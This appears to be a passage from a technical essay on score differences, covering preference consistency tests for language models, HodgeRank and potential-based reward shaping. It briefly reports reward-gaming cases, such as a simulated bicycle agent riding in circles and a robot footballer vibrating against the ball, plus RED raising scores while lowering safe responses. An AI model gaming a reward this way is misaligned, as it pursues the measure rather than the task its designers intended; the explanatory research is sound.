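It therefore helps to score both situations with the same model, on texts that are as alike as possible, so that an error in one score is likely to recur in the other and cancel when they are subtracted. Using the same random events in both situations likewise reduces the effect of luck on the difference. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same random events. In a game where a dinosaur must avoid obstacles, the method estimates whether jumping would have been better given the obstacles that actually came. Agents trained this way hit 3.3% of obstacles, compared with 7.3% for agents trained on alternatives with fresh random obstacles, although results for the second group varied widely between runs.

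Sharing the luck helps less when the value of the action depends on the luck. If an umbrella is useful only in rain, comparing taking it with leaving it in the same weather doesn't remove the weather's effect on the difference. Kim and colleagues prove that their method reduces variance when the luck that affects all actions equally is large enough relative to the luck that changes their relative value. With four actions per comparison, including the real one, it is enough for the first kind of luck to have a standard deviation about 3.8 times that of the second.

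### Two accurate predictors and a poor difference

Accuracy on levels is weak evidence of accuracy on gains. If true scores have a standard deviation of 5 across patients and a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model explains 99% of the variance. But if its errors on the two scores being compared are independent, it will still get the sign of a 0.3 gain wrong about a third of the time.

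Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, show that the problem can arise even when each predictor is sensible for its own data. In their example, a treatment adds exactly 1 to everyone's outcome, but the data contain many untreated people and only ten treated ones, so a careful analyst fits a straight line to the treated outcomes. The untreated outcomes clearly show two jumps, and the analyst fits those as well. Subtracting one curve from the other gives an estimated benefit with two jumps, although the true benefit is constant. Fitting two separate models and subtracting is called a T-learner, for "two".

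An S-learner fits a single model to everyone, with the treatment as one of the inputs. The estimated difference is the change in the prediction when that input is switched on. The model can use what the two groups have in common, but its predictions may not reflect the treatment at all, which biases the estimated gain towards zero. The same can happen when a reward model scores a long text with and without a kind remark, because the remark is a small part of the input. If the remark doesn't affect the score, both scores contain nearly the same error, so the difference has almost no noise but is still wrong. The variance formula doesn't show this bias because it measures only the spread of the errors.

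Künzel and colleagues propose an X-learner, which models the gain directly. For each treated person, it subtracts the untreated model's prediction from the actual outcome, then fits a simple curve to these estimated gains. It does the reverse for untreated people and takes a weighted average of the two curves. In the example, the jumps appear in both the treated outcomes and the untreated predictions, so they cancel before the final curve is fitted. No method was best in all of their simulations. The S-learner did well when the treatment mostly had no effect, and the T-learner did well when the two groups' outcomes followed unrelated patterns. With enough data, the choice can stop mattering. In a voting experiment with about 229,000 people, the S- and T-learners' estimates correlated at 0.99.

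A developer can't directly check which method is right, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the medicine. Text is easier to check, since a judge can read both versions. Bradley-Terry training fits differences directly, as does Whitfill and Slocum's training on payments. This gives some protection against error for pairs like those in the training data, but much less for comparisons the judges never made.

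### Picking the largest gain

People often estimate many gains to choose the best option, which also biases the chosen option's estimate upward. Suppose ten replies would each add 0.3 to a conversation, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.77. So the reply that looks best will have an average estimated gain of $0.3+0.77=1.07$, more than three times its true gain. With a hundred equally good replies, the average estimate rises to about 1.55.

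Even if the errors favour no reply in advance, choosing the reply with the highest score tends to select one whose error raised its score. If the replies differ in quality, the winner will tend to be better than average, but its estimated gain will still be too high on average. Correlated errors reduce this problem too, because an error common to all the replies doesn't affect which one wins. At a correlation of 0.9 between all the scores, including the comparison case, the winner of ten replies shows an average gain of about 0.54.

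One remedy is to pull the estimate towards the average gain. If true gains vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the comparison case's score is known exactly, the best guess keeps $0.09/(0.09+0.25)\approx 26\%$ of the winner's estimated lead over that average. An estimated gain of 1.07 then becomes about 0.5. Another remedy is to choose the winner with one set of scores and measure its gain with another. The second set needs fresh judgments or a model trained on different data, because running the same model again on the same text will usually reproduce the error that made the reply win.

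## When gains agree whatever route is taken

In the medicine table, the patient's gains had the same total whether the medicine or the nurse came first. The same is true of any gains computed by subtracting scores. If a judge estimates each gain directly, the totals for the two orders may differ, and then no set of scores can reproduce the judge's gains.

### Why score differences always agree

Let $W$ give every situation one number, and take any route $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$. The gains along it sum to

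$$[W(s_1)-W(s_0)]+[W(s_2)-W(s_1)]+\dots+[W(s_n)-W(s_{n-1})]=W(s_n)-W(s_0)$$

Every score between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. All routes between the same two situations therefore have the same total, and any route that returns to its start has a total of zero.

The proof requires only that $W$ gives each situation one number, so the result is not evidence that a score is right. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ranking method that shuffles the candidates at random and takes every comparison from the shuffled list. The method's comparisons never contradict each other.

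The result holds even when the amount a good adds depends on what else the patient has. For example, the patient starts with nothing, gets medicine A, gets the nurse, loses A and then loses the nurse. The gains are +4, +4, −7 and −1. Adding A to nothing raises the score by 4, and removing it while the nurse is there lowers the score by 7, but the four gains still sum to zero.

The guarantee is still useful, because a process that accepts only rises in a single score can't go round in circles. *TAME* (2026), on systems that improve themselves by accepting proposed changes, describes three versions of a system with these scores in three categories:

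| Category | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

B beats A in two of the three categories, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two. A system that accepts any change that wins most categories can therefore go from A to B to C and back to A forever. A system that requires the average to rise will accept none of these changes, because all three averages are 0.6. Designers of training rewards also rely on gains and losses cancelling around a loop, which stops an agent from collecting reward by going in circles.

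### From judged gains to a score

Now suppose we have judgments but no scores. Let $g(x,y)$ be the judged gain from moving from $x$ to $y$, with $g(y,x)=-g(x,y)$. If these gains sum to zero around every loop, then there is a score $u$ such that $g(x,y)=u(y)-u(x)$ for all $x$ and $y$.

To build it, pick any situation $o$ and give it a score of 0. Give every other situation $x$ the total of the gains along some route from $o$ to $x$. The choice of route doesn't matter, because going out by one route and back by another is a loop, and its total is zero. Now take any judged pair $x$ and $y$. A route from $o$ to $x$ followed by the step to $y$ is a route from $o$ to $y$, so

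$$W(y)=W(x)+g(x,y)$$

and the judged gain is the difference between the two scores. Starting from a different situation would only add a constant to every score. If the comparisons fall into unconnected groups, each group has its own constant.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, call such a score a potential, as physicists do. They point out that prices work the same way. If a trader can change pounds into euros, euros into dollars and dollars back into pounds and end up with more pounds than she started with, no single list of prices fits the exchange rates. The logarithms of the rates act as gains, and when the trader makes a profit, the gains around the loop don't sum to zero.

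When judges have compared every pair, checking the triangles is enough, because the comparisons split any longer loop into triangles. When some comparisons are missing, longer loops need checking too. Suppose judges compare four situations only in a ring, and rate each as 1 better than the one before. The ring contains no triangles, but the gains around it sum to 4 instead of 0.

The check also needs the sizes of the gains. If judges record only which option won, and every win counts as 1, even a consistent ranking of three options gives a loop sum of 1. Researchers with such data instead count cycles, in which the first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

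### A triangle that doesn't close

Suppose a judge says that moving from X to Y gains 2, moving from Y to Z gains 1, and moving from X to Z gains 1. Going from X to Y to Z and back to X gives $2+1-1=2$. The judge's ranking is consistent, with Z above Y above X, but no scores can reproduce all three gains.

One can still look for the scores that come closest. Fix X at 0 and choose the scores $y$ and $z$ to minimize

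$$(y-2)^2+(z-y-1)^2+(z-1)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2y-z=1$ and $2z-y=2$, so $y=4/3$ and $z=5/3$.

| Step | Judged gain | Gain from the fitted scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Y to Z | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Z to X | −1 | −5/3 | 2/3 |

The fit spreads the discrepancy of 2 equally over the three steps. It can't identify a mistaken judgment, because changing any one of the three by 2 would close the loop. Subtracting the fitted scores gives a gain of 1/3 from Y to Z, where the judge gave 1.

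Jiang and colleagues' method, HodgeRank, does this for any network of comparisons. It splits the judged gains into a part that comes from a single score and a part that only goes round in loops. The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the original gains, so each part accounts for a measurable share of the data. In the triangle, the squares of the judged gains sum to 6 and those of the remainders sum to 4/3, so the loop part accounts for 22%. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this part a "certificate of reliability" for the scores.

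HodgeRank then divides the loop part into inconsistency round triangles and inconsistency that appears only round longer loops, as in the ring of four. If most of the inconsistency is in the triangles, the order of similar items is unreliable, but the order of very different ones may be sound. Jiang and colleagues imagine a panel of gourmets who can't agree how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

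The loop part isn't necessarily error, since a judge who weighs several criteria can produce it, as the three categories did in *TAME*. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) therefore combines a Bradley-Terry score with a separate cyclic component in its proposed preference model for training language models.

### Testing language models for a single score

Gains among three options can also fail to add up when they are estimated from choices. Suppose a model picks Y over X 88% of the time, Z over Y 73% and Z over X 73%. The Bradley-Terry gaps are 2, 1 and 1, but the first two imply a gap of 3 between Z and X, which means Z should beat X 95% of the time. Perhaps the model still has a single score, and the logistic curve is the wrong link function.

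Chawla and colleagues, whose cycle of athlete, executive and old woman appeared earlier, used a test that doesn't depend on the curve. If one score underlies the choices, the gap from X to Z is the sum of the gaps from X to Y and from Y to Z, so it is at least as large as either. As long as larger gaps never make a choice less reliable, Z must then beat X at least as often as Y does, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. In the example, Z beats X 73% of the time and Y beats X 88% of the time, which violates the condition by 15 percentage points.

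Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models chose between two options: the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger American city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair several times, under four prompt wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

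The researchers measured the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity over all triples. Chance produces some shortfall even when a single score underlies the choices. To estimate how much, they ranked items by average win rate, fitted the best non-decreasing curve from differences in win rate to choice probabilities, and simulated 1,000 datasets from that curve. In nearly all cases the real shortfall was larger than chance could explain.

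Mixing prompts or presentation orders could create inconsistency, so they repeated the test separately within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess shortfall persisted in all eight for every model and task they report. The median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess that small might come from the test itself, because average win rates only approximate the underlying scores.

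Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several orderings, each internally consistent. Suppose a model ranks Z above Y above X 60% of the time, and Y above X above Z the other 40%. Then Y always beats X, while Z beats both Y and X 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require Z to beat X every time.

They fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley-Terry models, with some choices made by coin flip. On pairs held out from the fitting, the mixtures usually predicted choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. Some orderings looked like competing values and others like confusion about facts. Denver, the 19th-largest American city, ranked 3rd in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings and 41st in its main one.

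However, the mixture explanation doesn't cover every case. The method found just one ordering for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas and for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, yet their excess shortfalls were 3.3 and 7.7 points. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give another reason for doubt. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling. They collected 60 sets of comparisons among seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. In 36 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking, but in only 8 of those did the model give each of these answers a probability of at least 90%. Only 13 of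 the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Every mixture of Bradley-Terry models is also a mixture of rankings, so Chawla and colleagues' explanation can't be exactly right for the other 47, although a set can fail this test by a small margin. The models answered without reasoning first, which might have made them less consistent.

### Why one score can still predict most choices

Other studies find that a single score predicts language models' choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted one set of utilities to each of seven models in each of four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The 28 fits predicted choices on the 5% of pairs held out with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

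These results are compatible with those of Chawla and colleagues, because accuracy measures only whether the scores predict the right winner. In the failing triangle, the fitted scores of 0, 4/3 and 5/3 predict all three winners correctly, although the gains are badly inconsistent. Zhou and Ackerman also set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so a 55% preference would usually look the same as a 99% one. Many of their pairs were also easy, since the options included saving 60 humans and saving one cockroach.

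*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured both properties on the same judgments. A model called JEV compared every pair among 80 responses, and fewer than 1% of the 82,160 triples formed a cycle. In a test on choice probabilities, the direction of preference was consistent in 98% of triples, but strong stochastic transitivity held in only 80%. A score fitted to such judgments will usually get the sign of a gain right, but the size of the gain is less trustworthy.

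Pooling can also make a model look more consistent than it is. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over six levels of severity and both presentation orders, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 separate sets. For three of the models, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A score fitted to pooled choices may therefore describe an average that the model does not follow in any single context.

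Even a score that predicts choices accurately may not measure anything that matters to the model outside the choice task. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred the writing done for the models' highly ranked outcomes only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

### Cycles among language-model judges

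Language models also judge other models' answers, and estimates of how often their judgments form cycles vary widely. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. For judges of long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found at most 1.7% among four judges. That low rate covers only the judges' most stable choices, because they counted a triple only if the judge chose the same summary in both presentation orders for all three pairs. In the worst settings, fewer than 165 of the 800 triples met that condition.

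Brocai and Becker argue that most of this inconsistency does little harm to rankings. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), they tested six judges on two collections of 200 texts and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with presentation order. They found no strict cycles, but in 4% to 29% of triples, depending on the judge and the texts, A tied with B and B tied with C, yet A beat C or lost to it. A single score can easily produce this pattern, because two gaps too small for the judge to detect can add up to one that is large enough.

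The judges contradicted themselves mostly on texts of similar quality, where mistakes barely affect the final ranking. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the accuracy of the ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on texts of very different quality, but at only 0.25 with consistency on texts of similar quality.

Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should come first, and found that the share of triples that form cycles stayed roughly constant as the list grew. They argue that this share would have fallen if cycles came only from close cases. But their prediction assumes that each new item extends the range of scores, and they varied the length of the list by taking random subsets of the same people. A random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the full list, whatever causes the cycles, so the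 constant rate doesn't show that the models contradict themselves on easy cases.

Brocai and Becker's finding is less reassuring for marginal values than for rankings, because judges are least consistent when situations are close in score. A kind remark or one step of reasoning often makes only a small difference, so the situations with and without it score similarly. If a judge has estimated the gain from each of several small steps, we can check those estimates by having it compare the last situation directly with the first. The sum of the gains should match the direct estimate, and any discrepancy is the loop sum.

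## How score differences can be added to a reward

Gains that cancel around every loop are useful in training agents. Often the only reward comes at the end of a long task, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach it. Designers add smaller rewards for progress. They call this reward shaping, after the way people train animals. But these rewards can teach an agent behavior its designers didn't want.

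In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it collected reward by riding in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar problem with a robot footballer. Its designers added a reward for getting the ball, so it vibrated against the ball to touch it repeatedly and never tried to score.

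Klassen reduces the bicycle to a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. Each trip forward and back then earns 1, so an agent with unlimited time can earn more than 100 by repeating the trip and never reaching the goal. To fix this, Klassen gives the positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in score to the reward for each move. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now earns −4. The round trip earns −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

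### The shaping theorem

At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. The best policy has the highest average return.

A potential $\Phi$ gives each state one number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add

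$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ without changing which policies are best. This is potential-based shaping. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

The proof is a discounted version of the telescoping sum. Along a route $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the added rewards contribute

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

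because the two terms for each state in between carry the same power of $\gamma$ and cancel. If the route goes on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to nothing. If the route ends, the designer sets the potential of its last state to zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does and however its luck turns out.

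Now let $Q(s,a)$ be the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. With shaping it becomes

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The potential doesn't depend on the action, so it lowers or raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount. If two actions were worth 10 and 8 in a state with potential 6, they are now worth 4 and 2. The best action is still best by the same margin, and a policy that was nearly optimal is still nearly optimal.

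The proof holds for any bounded potential, so a welfare score can serve as the potential even if its zero is arbitrary, its unit varies or it ranks some states wrongly. Shaping is therefore much less demanding than using the score as the whole reward. The size of each difference still affects how quickly the agent learns.

The most helpful potential is the best return from each state, $V^*(s)$. With that choice, the shaped reward averages zero for a best action and less than zero for any worse action, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Designers rarely know $V^*$, but they can estimate it. Klassen explains that in one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and every step gave a reward of −1. Ng and colleagues estimated $V^*$ as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

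A patient's present welfare may be a poor estimate of $V^*$. If an operation makes her feel worse for a week and better for years, a potential based on how she feels today gives the surgeon a negative reward for operating, followed by positive ones as she recovers. Operating is still the best policy, but an agent may take longer to discover it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner shaped by a fixed potential makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potential as its first guess about how good each state is. A bad first guess slows learning, but a learner with enough experience will correct it.

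### When other additions are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping reward isn't a discounted difference of potentials, adding it makes a worse policy look best in some task. To see why in the case without discounting, suppose the added reward totals 2 along one route between two states and 1 along another. If the task's own rewards total 0.5 more along the second route, the agent should take that route, but shaping makes the first look better by 0.5. If the added reward has the same total along every route between any two states, the totals define a potential, by the argument in the previous section.

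This result applies when the designer doesn't know the task. Ng and colleagues state that other changes may be safe under further assumptions about the task. *Reward Shaping* calls the converse partial because its proof assumes something about which transitions between states are possible. In a known task, a single bonus of 0.1 doesn't change the best policy if that policy leads every other by 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the best policies in any task. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterize all the transformations that preserve the best policies in a given task.

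*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a test for rewards attached to steps. Such rewards are safe to follow if, after every possible history, each action that maximizes the total step reward also maximizes the final outcome. But a designer can apply this test only by already knowing which actions lead to the best outcome, and a designer who knew that would have little need for shaping. Potential-based shaping doesn't require this knowledge, because the designer only has to check the formula.

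### Why the discount belongs inside the difference

Parr notes that people sometimes leave out $\gamma$ and reward the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent goes from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back.

| | First step | Second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 3 | −3 | 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Discounted difference | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 |

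The plain differences sum to zero, but the loss comes a step later than the gain, so it counts for less. If the agent could finish its task from the first state for a reward of 1, going around the loop once first would bring $0.3+0.81\times1=1.11$. The same comparison holds after every loop, so the agent has reason never to finish.

One can write the plain difference as

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

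The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest is a reward for being in a high-scoring state. It equals a tenth of the score when $\gamma=0.9$, which accounts for the 0.3 per loop.

The discounted form can look odd step by step. An agent that reaches the state with potential 3 and stays there receives 2.7 on arrival and then $0.9\times3-3=-0.3$ at every later step. The later losses have a discounted value of 2.7, so the total is still zero. Someone who read each step's reward as a measure of welfare would conclude that a patient who stays well is getting worse. A two-step loop that starts and ends in the higher state has a total of $-3+0.81\times3=-0.57$, which is also harmless because every other two-step path from that state back to itself has the same total.

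Rewards without the guarantee can still work well, and they are more worth trying when the agent learns almost nothing without shaping. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid puzzles. These rewards omit the discount correction, so, as the paper notes, they carry no guarantee. In a puzzle where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time with rewards that the language model had revised after short trial runs. But in a smaller version of the puzzle, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without shaping and only 85.3% of the time with rewards that the model had written in one attempt, though results varied widely between runs.

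### The potential where a trajectory ends

The proof set the last state's potential to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that an agent may otherwise prefer a worse goal. In its example, the agent chooses between two goals, and the run ends when it reaches either one. The first goal gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for entering the first goal and $100+10\gamma$ for entering the second. At $\gamma=0.9$ these are 900 and 109, so the agent picks the first goal, as it does for any $\gamma$ above 10/99.

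The cause is the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which depends on where the agent's actions take it. Even with a single goal, the term depends on how long the agent takes to arrive. At $\gamma=0.9$, a goal with potential 10 adds 5.9 after 5 steps and 3.5 after 10. This extra reward for speed can change how the agent trades speed against safety. In Klassen's row, the goal has a potential of 9, which does no harm because there is only one goal and no discounting.

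Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the final move to zero. This doesn't work, because the same difference in potential can reappear between the states just before the two goals. The potential itself has to be zero in the state where a run ends, even if a time limit ended it. That state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

Under this rule, the agent loses any gains from shaping with a welfare score when the conversation ends. Suppose the user's score rises from 0 to 6 during a conversation, which then ends. The last step has a shaping reward of −6, and the discounted shaping rewards for the whole conversation sum to zero. If a developer wants to reward the agent for how the user feels at the end, the task reward has to include that.

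### A potential that is still being learned

A welfare score may change during training as its developers collect more judgments. Two papers appear to disagree about whether this breaks the guarantee. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how much more text a language model will write, and discusses using the prediction as a potential. It warns that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential changes along with the policy, and advises freezing the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training and states that the guarantee still holds.

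Müller and Kudenko cite Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, who proved a version of the theorem for changing potentials. Let $\Phi_t$ be the potential in use when the agent arrives at $s_t$. The added reward must then be

$$\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\Phi_t(s_t)$$

so each state keeps the number that it had when the agent arrived there. The sum then telescopes as before, even though the agent might find a different number on its next visit.

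A program that scores both states with the newest potential breaks this rule. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one that the model scores at 3. Developers then update the model, which raises the second state's score to 5, and the run ends on the agent's next step. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, the two rewards are 2.7 and −3, and their discounted total is zero. With the newest potential, the rewards are 2.7 and −5, and the total is −1.8, so the agent loses reward for visiting a state whose score has since risen.

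Zhang, Yang and colleagues are therefore right that the theorem for fixed potentials doesn't cover a changing one, and Müller and Kudenko are right that the guarantee can still hold. But Müller and Kudenko's algorithm doesn't follow the 2012 rule exactly. It stores the agent's past moves and trains on them repeatedly. After every update to the potential, it recalculates all the stored shaping rewards with the new potential, so a stored move no longer carries the scores from the time of the visit. The original 1999 theorem applies because, until the next update, all the training data come from a single potential.

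If an algorithm trained on stored moves without recalculating their rewards, even rewards that had followed the 2012 rule could mislead it. One action from a state might be stored with an old score of 3, and another, tried later, with the new score of 5. The two actions would then differ by 2 only because the algorithm had tried them at different times.

Devlin and Kudenko also tested a potential that never settles. Their agent had to get through a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 runs each, the agent learned the 41-step route in both conditions, but more slowly than an agent without shaping.

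The guarantee is weaker with several agents. Shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested a two-agent game in which pairs without shaping learned the best joint behaviour less than 10% of the time. Pairs shaped with random potentials explored differently and learned it more often.

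### Rewarding gains and rewarding levels

A developer can also add the learned score itself to the reward at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking robots, compares this approach, which rewards the current value of $\Phi$, with rewarding its improvement. Rewarding the current value loses the guarantee that comes with rewarding improvement. If the scores are positive, it also gives the agent a reason to make the task last longer.

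Müller and Kudenko compared the two uses in simulated tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. A model that reads images judged which of two pictures was closer to the goal, and they trained a Bradley-Terry score on its judgments. Used as a potential, the score helped agents learn in all five main tasks. An earlier method that adds such a score directly to the reward helped about as much in two of them, but interfered with learning a good policy in the other three. The model's judgments were often wrong. In the button task, 59.4% were right, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same picture. In two further tasks, the judgments were no more accurate than always choosing the same picture, yet agents that used the score as a potential still did slightly better than agents without shaping. Each result is based on only five training runs.

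The researchers then replaced the image model with labels of known accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, agents that used the score as a potential eventually learned to open a door. They tended to do worse than agents trained without shaping at first and better later, perhaps because the misleading rewards made them explore more.

In all of these experiments, the task had its own reward. If the score difference is the only reward, the theorem is no help, because there is no best policy to preserve. With discounted differences and a terminal potential of zero, every policy has the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$. To train a policy on score differences alone, a developer must depart from the theorem's conditions, for example by keeping the potential of the final state.

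Plain gains with no discounting keep exactly that. Consider two patients whose welfare starts at 0 and is then measured on three days:

| Welfare | Total gain | Sum of the three later levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 0, 1, 1, 6 | 6 | 8 |

A reward for gains is larger for the second history, which ends higher, while a reward for levels is larger for the first, in which the patient feels well for all three days. Rewarding gains ignores how long she waited to recover. Rewarding levels requires assuming that welfare on different days can be added together, which is a substantial claim about welfare.

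Rewarding levels also requires a meaningful zero when histories differ in length. Three days at a score of 1 total 3, which is more than the 2.4 from two days at 1.2. If we subtract 1 from every score, the totals become 0 and 0.4, and the order reverses.

Discounting brings the two rewards closer together. With plain gains and $\gamma=0.9$, the first history earns 5 and the second earns $1+0.81\times5=5.05$. At $\gamma=0.8$, the second earns only 4.2, so a reward for gains now favours the first history as well. If a history never ends and its levels stay bounded, then

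$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[W(s_{t+1})-W(s_t)\big]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t W(s_{t+1})-W(s_0)$$

so rewarding plain gains favours the same policies as rewarding discounted levels.

This identity explains the disagreement in the table. A total of plain gains treats the last level as if it continued forever, while a sum of levels includes nothing after the third day. If the second patient leaves hospital on the third day and stays at 6 for years, the gains are the better measure of what her treatment achieved. If she dies that night, the sum of levels is the better measure, because she had only one good day while the first patient had three.

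## Score differences as step rewards for language models

Developers who train a language model with a reward model could also use the reward model as a potential, because it can score unfinished responses. Ordinary training uses only the score of the finished response and gives all of it to the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The reply begins with "Yes", which answers the question, and scores 0.8. Ordinary training gives the whole 0.8 to the marker that ends the reply and nothing to "Yes".

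### Crediting each token with the change in score

RED, short for reward redistribution, applies the reward model's scoring layer at every token instead of only at the last. Each token then earns the score of the text up to and including it, minus the score of the text before it:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ is the first part of the reply, up to token $t$. Suppose the model scores the prompt alone at 0.1, the text up to "Yes" at 0.6 and the finished reply at 0.8. Then "Yes" earns 0.5, the other tokens earn 0.2 between them, and the whole reply earns 0.7. The total is always the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, which is the same for every reply.

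Without discounting, RED keeps the guarantee of the shaping theorem. The task reward is the final score, and the potential is the score of the text so far, except that the potential is zero once the reply has ended. The last token therefore earns $R(x,y)+0-R(x,y_{\le T-1})$, as in RED. With discounting, the plain differences would also reward high scores on partial replies.

Li and colleagues tested RED on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With LLaMA-7B on a question-answering dataset, the average reward-model score was 1.46 when the last token received the whole reward and 3.48 with RED. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning 33.5% of the time without RED and 59.5% with it. Other gains were much smaller. For example, the same model's score on summaries of Reddit posts rose only from 0.218 to 0.222. In one of five comparisons on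 a dataset with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44% to 37%. Better credit assignment helps a model raise its score even where the score is a poor measure of quality.

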